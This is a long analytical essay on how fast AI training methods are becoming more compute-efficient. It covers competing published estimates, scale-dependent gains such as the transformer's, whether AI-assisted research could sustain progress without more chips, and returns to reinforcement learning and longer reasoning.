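### The later estimates

Whitfill and colleagues use METR's time horizons to estimate how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. When horizons doubled every seven months, they grew 3.3x a year. Tenfold more compute makes a horizon about 2.8 times as long, so 3.3x growth requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If training compute grows 4x a year, better methods must contribute a further factor of 3.5.

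This result probably needs updating. If horizons now double every four months while training compute grows 5x a year, the same calculation gives about 20x a year. Either methods have been improving much faster since reasoning models arrived, or the link between compute and horizons has changed. Whitfill and colleagues measured that link on older models without reasoning training, so the second explanation is quite plausible.

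The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher tracked the least compute that reached each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks. The median efficiency gain across those scores was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60x. The median seems the better guide, because one score gave 30,000x and an average is sensitive to such outliers.

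The 10x guess used in earlier calculations comes from Anson Ho, who led two of the other studies and reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model of prediction error | About 3x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
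| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Scores on 38 benchmarks | Statistical model of capability | 6x | 1x–50x across Llama families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, check | Same scores | Least compute at a fixed level | 10x | 2x–400x across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Statistical model of horizons | 3.5x | 2x–37x (95%) |
| Scher for MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute at a fixed level | 16x–60x; his overall guess is 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
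| Anson Ho of Epoch AI | Published estimates | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Ho doubts it is a coincidence that such different approaches all point to gains of several times a year. That is fair, but most of the recent estimates rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so errors in those figures would affect them together.

A simpler comparison also suggests that efficiency grows several-fold each year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies efficiency gains of 2x to 5x a year.

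### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers don't know how much compute was used to train most of the best closed models, so they leave those models out when they estimate efficiency gains. If the first model to reach some level of performance is missing, the trend line has to start with a later one. If that later model was trained inefficiently, the fall in compute after it will look too steep.

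The statistical models also rest on little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* bases its main estimate on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone imply efficiency gains of 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20x, a difference the researchers couldn't explain. When they estimated the effect of compute from all the models, they got 2.7x to 3.5x, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20x, so the same data can support almost any figure in the usual range.

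Developers also differ greatly in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models and finds that methods shared across the field improved 7.5x between its first and last periods, or about 3.5x a year. But at any given time, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. A study that compares an inefficient company's model with an efficient company's later one will count much of the gap between the companies as progress over time.

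Estimates from the same data vary widely with the estimation method. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on the benchmark fell 50-fold, and among all developers it fell about 8,000-fold. If those falls took about two years, the yearly rates are roughly 7x and 90x, compared with 3.5x from the regression. The larger figures describe the most efficient small models, so they are weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

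Ho's earlier study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could have biased the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this a potentially devastating objection in his Epoch AI essay.

Distilled models also complicate these estimates, because researchers usually count the compute that trained the small model and ignore the larger model it learned from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models, and including them only changed its estimate from 6x to 5x. However, that comparison can't account for undisclosed distillation, which is common. Even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

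Training for particular benchmarks could also inflate the estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this by comparing capability scores from benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with scores from unreported benchmarks. Models did better on the reported ones by about two months' worth of progress, a difference that could be due to chance. This is decent evidence that test preparation doesn't explain most of the gains, though techniques developed for well-known benchmarks may also raise scores on similar unreported ones.

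The most serious gap is in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it uses for anyone to measure its efficiency properly. According to Epoch AI, the main public figure for its yearly progress is 3x, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without supporting reasoning. Recent frontier models depend heavily on post-training, so estimates for those models leave out one of the main things they should measure.

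A range of 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable for the frontier. The low end fits the studies designed most carefully to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, while the high end allows for gains from post-training. Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, which is probably faster than progress at the frontier.

### What the rates mean over four years

If training methods become 3x more efficient each year, they will be 81 times more efficient after four years. At 10x a year, they will be 10,000 times more efficient. For comparison, training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

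| Gain a year | Gain over four years | Equivalent number of 70-fold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 16x | 0.7 |
| 3x | 81x | 1.0 |
| 6x | 1,296x | 1.7 |
| 10x | 10,000x | 2.2 |
| 50x | 6.25 million x | 3.7 |

The totals at 3x and 10x differ by a factor of more than 100, but the gain in capability would be about one GPT generation at 3x and about two at 10x. Either would be a large improvement from better methods alone. These estimates assume that a gain in efficiency is as useful as the same increase in real compute, which isn't fully true of distillation or scale-dependent innovations.

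Forecasts depend heavily on how fast training methods are becoming more efficient. Genewein and colleagues used a rate of 3x in theirs but also cite the newer estimate of 6x, which would have roughly doubled their figure for the yearly growth of effective compute.

Tadepalli (2026) uses simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to test whether AI systems doing AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no extra chips or people. This acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

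### Better model designs

The best-known improvement in design is the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, with a 95% interval of 3x to 46x. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the transformer a much larger role, attributing to it 72% of the efficiency gains the paper measured (on a logarithmic scale). The share is larger because the paper finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the compute used.

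Another gain came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and worked out a better balance. Ho and colleagues calculate that this one-time correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of frontier models.

Researchers may invent another design as good as the transformer, but nobody can predict when. Progress doesn't depend entirely on such inventions. Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown after the transformer appeared and found no clear sign of one.

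### Better data

Model designs have changed too little to explain the recent pace of efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, the newer one would be about a million times more efficient. Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that their designs aren't very different. He thinks better data explains most of the efficiency gap, an argument he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge.

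Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now remove duplicates and low-quality text, choose the mix of subjects carefully, and add *synthetic data*, which is text that other models write for training. They also pay for tasks for models to practise on in reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek, which is famous for training good models cheaply, is only 2.3 times as efficient. Synthetic data may help explain this odd result. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text, which may suit them especially well to exam-style questions. A model like this can score well on such tests for the compute it used without being equally useful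 for other work.

The evidence that data matters most is only suggestive, because the statistical studies can't separate better data from better use of the same data. If data does matter most, continued progress is more plausible, because developers can remove duplicate text only once but can keep making new practice material for as long as they can pay for it. Cost is a concern, since material for one skill may do little for another. Generating synthetic data also takes compute, which most estimates leave out.

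### Distillation and reasoning training

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, gives some of the largest savings in compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. Developers can repeat this with every new frontier model.

Reasoning training is more important for frontier models. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that it improved early reasoning models' scores on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as much as about ten times more training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

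Some of the tenfold gain just moves compute from training to inference. The gain also came from introducing the technique. Developers can extend it to new kinds of task, but they need more practice tasks and more compute for RL to do so, and there is no reason to expect another tenfold gain each time.

Developers can most easily repeat the gains from distillation, which helps them catch up with leading models, and from work on data, which costs money. The transformer and reasoning models came about seven years apart. Efficiency gains near 10x a year at the frontier until 2030 would probably require at least one more discovery as large as those, while 3x a year seems achievable without one.

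### What would narrow the range

The most useful data would be each model's full training compute, with post-training, synthetic data and any larger teacher model counted separately. Developers already have these figures, and publishing them even a year late would let researchers directly estimate how fast frontier training methods are becoming more efficient.

Researchers could also run an experiment to learn how good a model ten times larger than GPT-4 would have been if OpenAI had trained it with the methods of 2023, which data on released models can't show. The experiment would cost roughly $100 million at today's chip prices and produce an outdated model, so nobody is likely to run it.

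Smaller versions of this experiment are affordable. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what GPT-4 cost to train, and on improvements in chips since then, a training run of 10²³ FLOP should now cost about $50,000. Researchers could train models of several sizes with the methods and data of 2020, 2023 and 2026, and test them all on new questions. The published experiments that compare old and new designs used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times less. A few dozen larger runs would show how much the newer methods help at each size, and whether the improvement came from the design or the data.

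## Whether efficiency gains can continue without more compute

Training methods have improved several-fold a year while training runs have also grown several-fold a year. If a shortage of money or chips stopped runs from growing, methods might improve more slowly. Some methods help mainly in large runs, so part of their benefit appears only as runs grow. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to new methods. But AI systems now do some of this research, and they might find improvements fast enough to make up for the missing compute.

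### A gain that grows with the training run

Most studies of software efficiency compare finished models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach, instead trained small models with old and new methods to see how much each change helped.

In one set of experiments, the researchers took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the gains were small. For example, a newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes gives 3.55x, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Studies that test improvements separately and multiply the results can therefore overstate progress.

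Their other experiments compared transformers with the older LSTM design at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They fitted the same formula to each design:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the prediction error, *C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage grows as *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

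At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The formula gives a ratio of about 29 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. They estimate that the changes made between 2012 and 2023 together produce a 3,360-fold gain at that size. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to the transformer and the better balance between model size and training text that developers adopted after 2022.

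Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller role for the transformer, but they said their figure could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute. The later experiments suggest roughly that.

### What would fade if the runs stopped growing

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives an example of the problem in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, a study that compared new models with LSTMs would record a tenfold gain in software efficiency, even though nobody had improved the methods since 2018.

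The measured rate of efficiency gains can depend heavily on the baseline model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each word passes through only part of the model. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no growth.

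Some of the measured gain in compute efficiency came from making training runs bigger. The total gain was 3,360x over eleven years, or 2.1x a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gives a gain of 155x, or 1.58x a year, for a fixed training run of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 155x is about 62% of 3,360x, so nearly 40% of the progress came from bigger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the share at about half, using a larger total from the same study.

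The remaining efficiency gains could fade too, because even at 10¹⁸ FLOP most of the gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Developers have already made that switch, so if compute were frozen, they would have to look for another one like it.

But the compute needed to train small models has kept falling since then. Gundlach examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. The size and the data stay the same, so neither bigger runs nor better text can explain the progress. He estimates that efficiency at this scale grew 1.61x a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2x with a rough allowance for better data and better use of it.

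Byrnes reaches a similar result from nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100 for better software and data, or 1.9x a year for seven years.

Methods seem to improve about 2x a year at a fixed, small size, compared with 3x to 10x a year at the frontier. Four years of 2x improvements would still be useful, but would add up to less than one GPT generation.

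I would not carry the 2x figure straight over to large models, though a developer planning for flat budgets has few better numbers.

The speedrun rewards tricks that work only at one size, and its founder says some of the contest's innovations probably won't scale. Neither comparison includes post-training, where much of the recent progress in frontier models has happened.

### How far the curves can stretch

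*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments of around 10¹⁷ FLOP to a budget of around 10²² FLOP. Over that distance, a small error in the exponents of its curves becomes a large error in the estimated total efficiency gain. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

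The estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also roughly halved between versions, from 6,930x in the ICML abstract to 3,360x in the current version. Relying on either total would be unwise. The finding that two changes explain most of the progress is more reliable, because it held whenever the researchers varied the exponents.

The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to learn how to scale LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap between the exponents, and the transformer's advantage would then grow more slowly with compute.

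The most important omission is everything after 2023, especially reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks RL probably also works better at larger scales, because training can reward a model only when it succeeds at a task, and small models may never succeed. But nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from RL changes with compute. Forethought also cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

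Some changes, however, help less as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering, according to which removing poor text helps small training runs but does less for larger ones, until with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a freeze in compute would preserve the gain from filtering.

### Measuring more often

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the problem is real but small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a future in which AI systems improve AI methods on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. Whether this happens depends on a quantity he calls *r*:

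*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. If doubling the research more than doubles efficiency (*r* above 1), the next doubling comes sooner. If it less than doubles efficiency (*r* below 1), each doubling takes longer than the last. Bigger training runs can inflate the measured growth in efficiency and make *r* look too high.

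Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct for this. In the example, the company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. But if it trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

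He argues that the distortion is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months. Once a new method is part of the baseline, its later growth no longer counts as new progress.

The experiments with LSTMs allow a harder test of this argument. Suppose a company finds only one innovation, which doubles efficiency at today's scale, and the innovation's advantage grows with compute as steeply as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs did. Suppose also that training compute then grows 5x a year for two years.

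| How the company measures its progress | Gain it reports after two years |
|---|---|
| New methods tested at the original size | 2.0x |
| New comparison every three months | 2.3x |
| New comparison every year | 3.7x |
| One comparison after two years | 7.0x |

The company overstates the growth rate by about 23% if it makes a comparison every three months, and by about 90% if it makes one every year. Davidson's argument therefore works well if companies measure every few months, or if most innovations are less steep than the transformer. Both are plausible, but he is guessing about the companies' methods.

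Even a small correction could matter. In Davidson's example, going from 3.3x to 2.5x lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. That would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, and the self-reinforcing process would no longer sustain itself.

His argument also gives little support to the older public estimates, which compare methods many years apart. It concerns the benefit of methods that researchers have already found. If researchers need growing amounts of compute to find new methods, careful measurement won't keep progress going.

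### Finding new methods also takes compute

A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay by a member of the team, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply have found them in small experiments and scaled them up.

Forethought suggests that more compute makes better methods easier to recognize. A new method has to compete with an old one that people have spent years tuning, so researchers are more likely to notice its advantage when that advantage is large. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM by a wide margin with today's compute, whereas researchers using 2012 levels of compute could easily have missed its advantage.

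A freeze in compute wouldn't immediately stop research on efficiency. Developers could keep running experiments at the largest scale they had reached, where they have had little time to explore what works. Forethought adds that the methods available at today's scale may be more valuable than past ones, in which case progress at fixed compute could be faster than the historical record suggests. There is no good way to check this in advance. The safer guess is that progress would slow gradually as researchers used up the improvements within reach.

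### Whether AI researchers could replace more chips

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

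METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI systems working alone would soon contribute more.

A rough calculation shows how large a claim this is. Suppose that before the acceleration, Anthropic's training compute grew 5x a year and its methods improved 3x a year, so its effective compute grew 15x. If capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute multiplies by ten, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires effective compute to grow

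15^1.9 ≈ 170x a year.

With training compute still growing 5x a year, methods would have to become about 34x more compute-efficient each year. Anthropic could then match its best model from a year earlier with about 3% of the compute. If methods kept improving at that rate after compute stopped growing, they alone would produce faster progress than methods and compute together did before.

But the true acceleration could be much smaller. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, which accounts for uncertainty beyond statistical error. At 1.3 times, the same calculation shows methods improving about 7x a year. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

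The result depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. In September, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. Its later figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x, and METR got a higher figure by including newer unreleased models.

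Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those are fair reasons for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

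The report is decent evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that AI could replace growth in compute, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, notes that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to its fast-growing spending on compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, since a company can also buy chips to run experiments and its AI assistants.

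Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research need chips to run. A company with a fixed stock of chips can therefore run more of these systems only by taking chips away from experiments or by reducing the compute each system uses, for example through more efficient inference.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. If staff really worked 12 times as fast while the company's models improved only twice as fast, something else must have limited progress, and a shortage of chips for experiments would be an obvious candidate.

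METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its view had changed several times during the investigation.

### Diminishing returns to more research

Progress can accelerate because of a one-time improvement in tools and then settle at a new pace. For it to keep accelerating without more chips, AI systems' ability to find improvements would have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining ones.

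The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that efficiency gains can continue without more compute. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they argue that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes a runaway acceleration less likely, though AI could still make research much faster.

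Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. He also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September. METR's findings have since weakened that point, but they don't settle whether the feedback can sustain itself.

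In a second post, Naam cites figures from OpenAI. The company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

This looks like strong evidence of diminishing returns, but the number of experiments only partly measures research. AI assistants may help people choose better experiments without running more of them. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available, however many ideas the assistants produce. If chips were the limit at OpenAI, the figures support the view that AI labour can't easily replace compute.

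Naam also challenges the idea that companies could run millions of AI researchers at once. He reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, at a given level of software. The experiments he reviews point to much weaker returns. Large groups of agents finish many separate problems faster, but adding agents helps less and less with a single hard problem, and sometimes the gains nearly stop.

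The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models have suddenly become very good at, because both reward persistence and contain many easy improvements that people have missed. About 10,000 OpenAI agents working at once reportedly solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours.

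The comparison is reasonable for some of the work, such as finding faster ways to run existing code. It is less convincing for new training methods, because a mathematical agent can check a proof with little compute, while an AI researcher may have to train a large model to learn whether an idea works. Groups of agents should therefore speed up research most where experiments need little compute.

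If training budgets stay flat, compute efficiency seems more likely to grow 2x to 3x a year than 10x, unless AI-assisted research has become as productive as the higher readings of METR's report imply. Those readings are based on one company over one year, when its compute was still growing.

### A test that would separate research from compute

Davidson wants companies to publish how much their methods improve at a fixed amount of training compute, a measure that would exclude gains that come only from bigger runs.

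To show that research labour had replaced compute as the main driver, a company would also have to report how much compute it used for experiments and AI assistants. Good evidence would be a year in which that total grew no more than 1.5x, roughly what better chips provide on a flat budget, while efficiency at the fixed size rose 3x or more. If efficiency grew quickly only in years when the company had many more chips for experiments, compute would still be the more likely driver.

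Waiting for such a year could take a long time, so a company could run a controlled experiment instead. It could randomly assign research teams with equal budgets to receive either extra AI assistants or extra chips for experiments. After six months, it could test every team's best method at the same training size. Larger gains from the teams with extra assistants would be direct evidence that AI labour can substitute for experiments, at least over the range tested.

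McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. That analysis would be far more useful than another benchmark trend if it included results at a fixed training size, which the company could publish without revealing its methods.

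## How much capability each increase in compute buys

If developers get several times more effective compute each year, scaling laws can predict fairly exactly how much their models' prediction error will fall. Nobody has a formula that good for useful ability, so the evidence for it comes from test scores and, increasingly, from the cost of reaching them.

### Prediction error

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its prediction error is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The scaling law that Ord starts from, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, relates the error *L* to training compute *C*:

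*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Ten times more compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same percentage, so a thousand times more compute lowers the error by about 29%.

Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this, recommending that both grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which used about as much training compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

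Hoffmann's formula has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues used, with a floor added:

*L* = 1.69 + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because the next word in a text isn't always predictable. When a developer balances model size (*N*) and the amount of training text (*D*) well, the rest of the error falls roughly as *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is compute, so ten times more compute removes about 30% of it.

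For Chinchilla, the formula gives a total error of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. Ten times more compute would cut that 0.25 by 30%, to about 0.17, but would cut the total error by only 4%.

### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

Prediction error is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose the solution to a math problem has 500 tokens, but only ten of them depend on getting the reasoning right. If the error is 3 on each of those ten and 1 on each of the others, the average is 1.04. A model that halves the error on the ten hard tokens lowers the average by only 3%, but it may now solve the problem.

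Small improvements also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step task without a mistake in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so in 61% of attempts.

This helps explain how ten times as much training compute could make time horizons about 2.8 times as long in experiments by Whitfill and colleagues, even though it barely lowers prediction error.

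A big jump in a test score, on the other hand, doesn't show that increases in compute still add as much capability as before. A model on the steep middle part of a benchmark's curve can gain 30 points from an improvement that would have added two points a year earlier.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of problems about analog circuits, shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its cheapest models at each level of performance cost roughly this much to run on 150 answers:

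| Score | Marks lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | just under $3 |
| 95% | 5% | $8 |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | $28 |

Going from 88% to 95% costs about 70 cents a point, and going from there to the top costs almost $6 a point. That looks like a steep fall in returns. But each time the cost doubles, the marks lost roughly halve, all the way up. A company that cares about how many mistakes it has to fix gets nearly the same return at the top as in the middle. (The rows are different models, and the last one lost marks worth only about two answers, so the pattern is rough.)

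Whether returns to compute are diminishing depends on the measure. Each extra FLOP has always added less capability than the one before, even during the years of fastest progress. It is more useful to ask whether a tenfold increase in compute adds less than the previous tenfold increase did, and whether anyone can still afford it.

### What developers get from reinforcement learning

The scaling laws describe pre-training. The returns to RL and inference are less well known.

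Ord's best-known estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plots the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord read each axis as covering about a hundredfold increase.

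With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times more. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with about 10,000 times more RL compute.

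Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training compute, roughly one GPT generation, would take about 1,000 times more inference compute or 1,000,000 times more RL compute, though he calls this an educated guess.

Increasing RL compute was still an efficient way to improve models while RL used only a small share of total compute. The table sets pre-training compute to 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total.

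| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Ord estimates that every row brings the same gain, about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. The early rows need very little extra compute, but once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, each further step needs nearly ten times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

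The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since then, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in returns. But the rise doesn't show that RL itself is still producing gains, because developers were also improving their data and methods.

### What they get from longer reasoning

According to Ord, reinforcement learning helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In the example he studied, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as the model it was built from. It scored somewhat higher at the same length, but most of its improvement came from writing more.

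Ord points out that the cost of longer reasoning recurs with every use. Suppose a company spends an extra $500 million on training. The improvement costs five cents a task if customers use the model for 10 billion tasks, and half a cent if they use it for 100 billion. If the company instead gets the same improvement by spending an extra five cents on reasoning for each task, 100 billion tasks cost an extra $5 billion. Heavier use lowers the cost per task of extra training but not of longer reasoning.

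Developers already give up some training efficiency for this reason. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3.1 model on almost 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. A larger model trained with the same compute would have been better, but each answer would have cost more to generate.

Making a model reliable through longer reasoning also takes a lot of compute. If 100 times more inference raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, and the score keeps following the same S-shaped curve, another hundredfold increase raises it to about 98.5%. Reaching 99.9% would take about 10,000 times as much inference as reaching 80%. Some models stop improving before they reach 80%, however long they reason.

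When different models are compared, the one that writes more doesn't always score higher. On *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 4,100 tokens per question and scored higher than three models that wrote between 25,000 and 52,000. This doesn't contradict Ord, because GPT-6.1 Sol might score even higher if it wrote more. But it means a developer can often get a better answer by improving the model, without paying for a longer answer.

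### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Jean-Stanislas Denain answered Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that the gains from RL come largely from longer answers, and that users pay for those longer answers at first. His main objection is that the cost doesn't last.

Denain gives FrontierMath as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold. Threefold in eight months is about fivefold in a year, and Denain puts the general trend at "very roughly" 5x to 10x a year.

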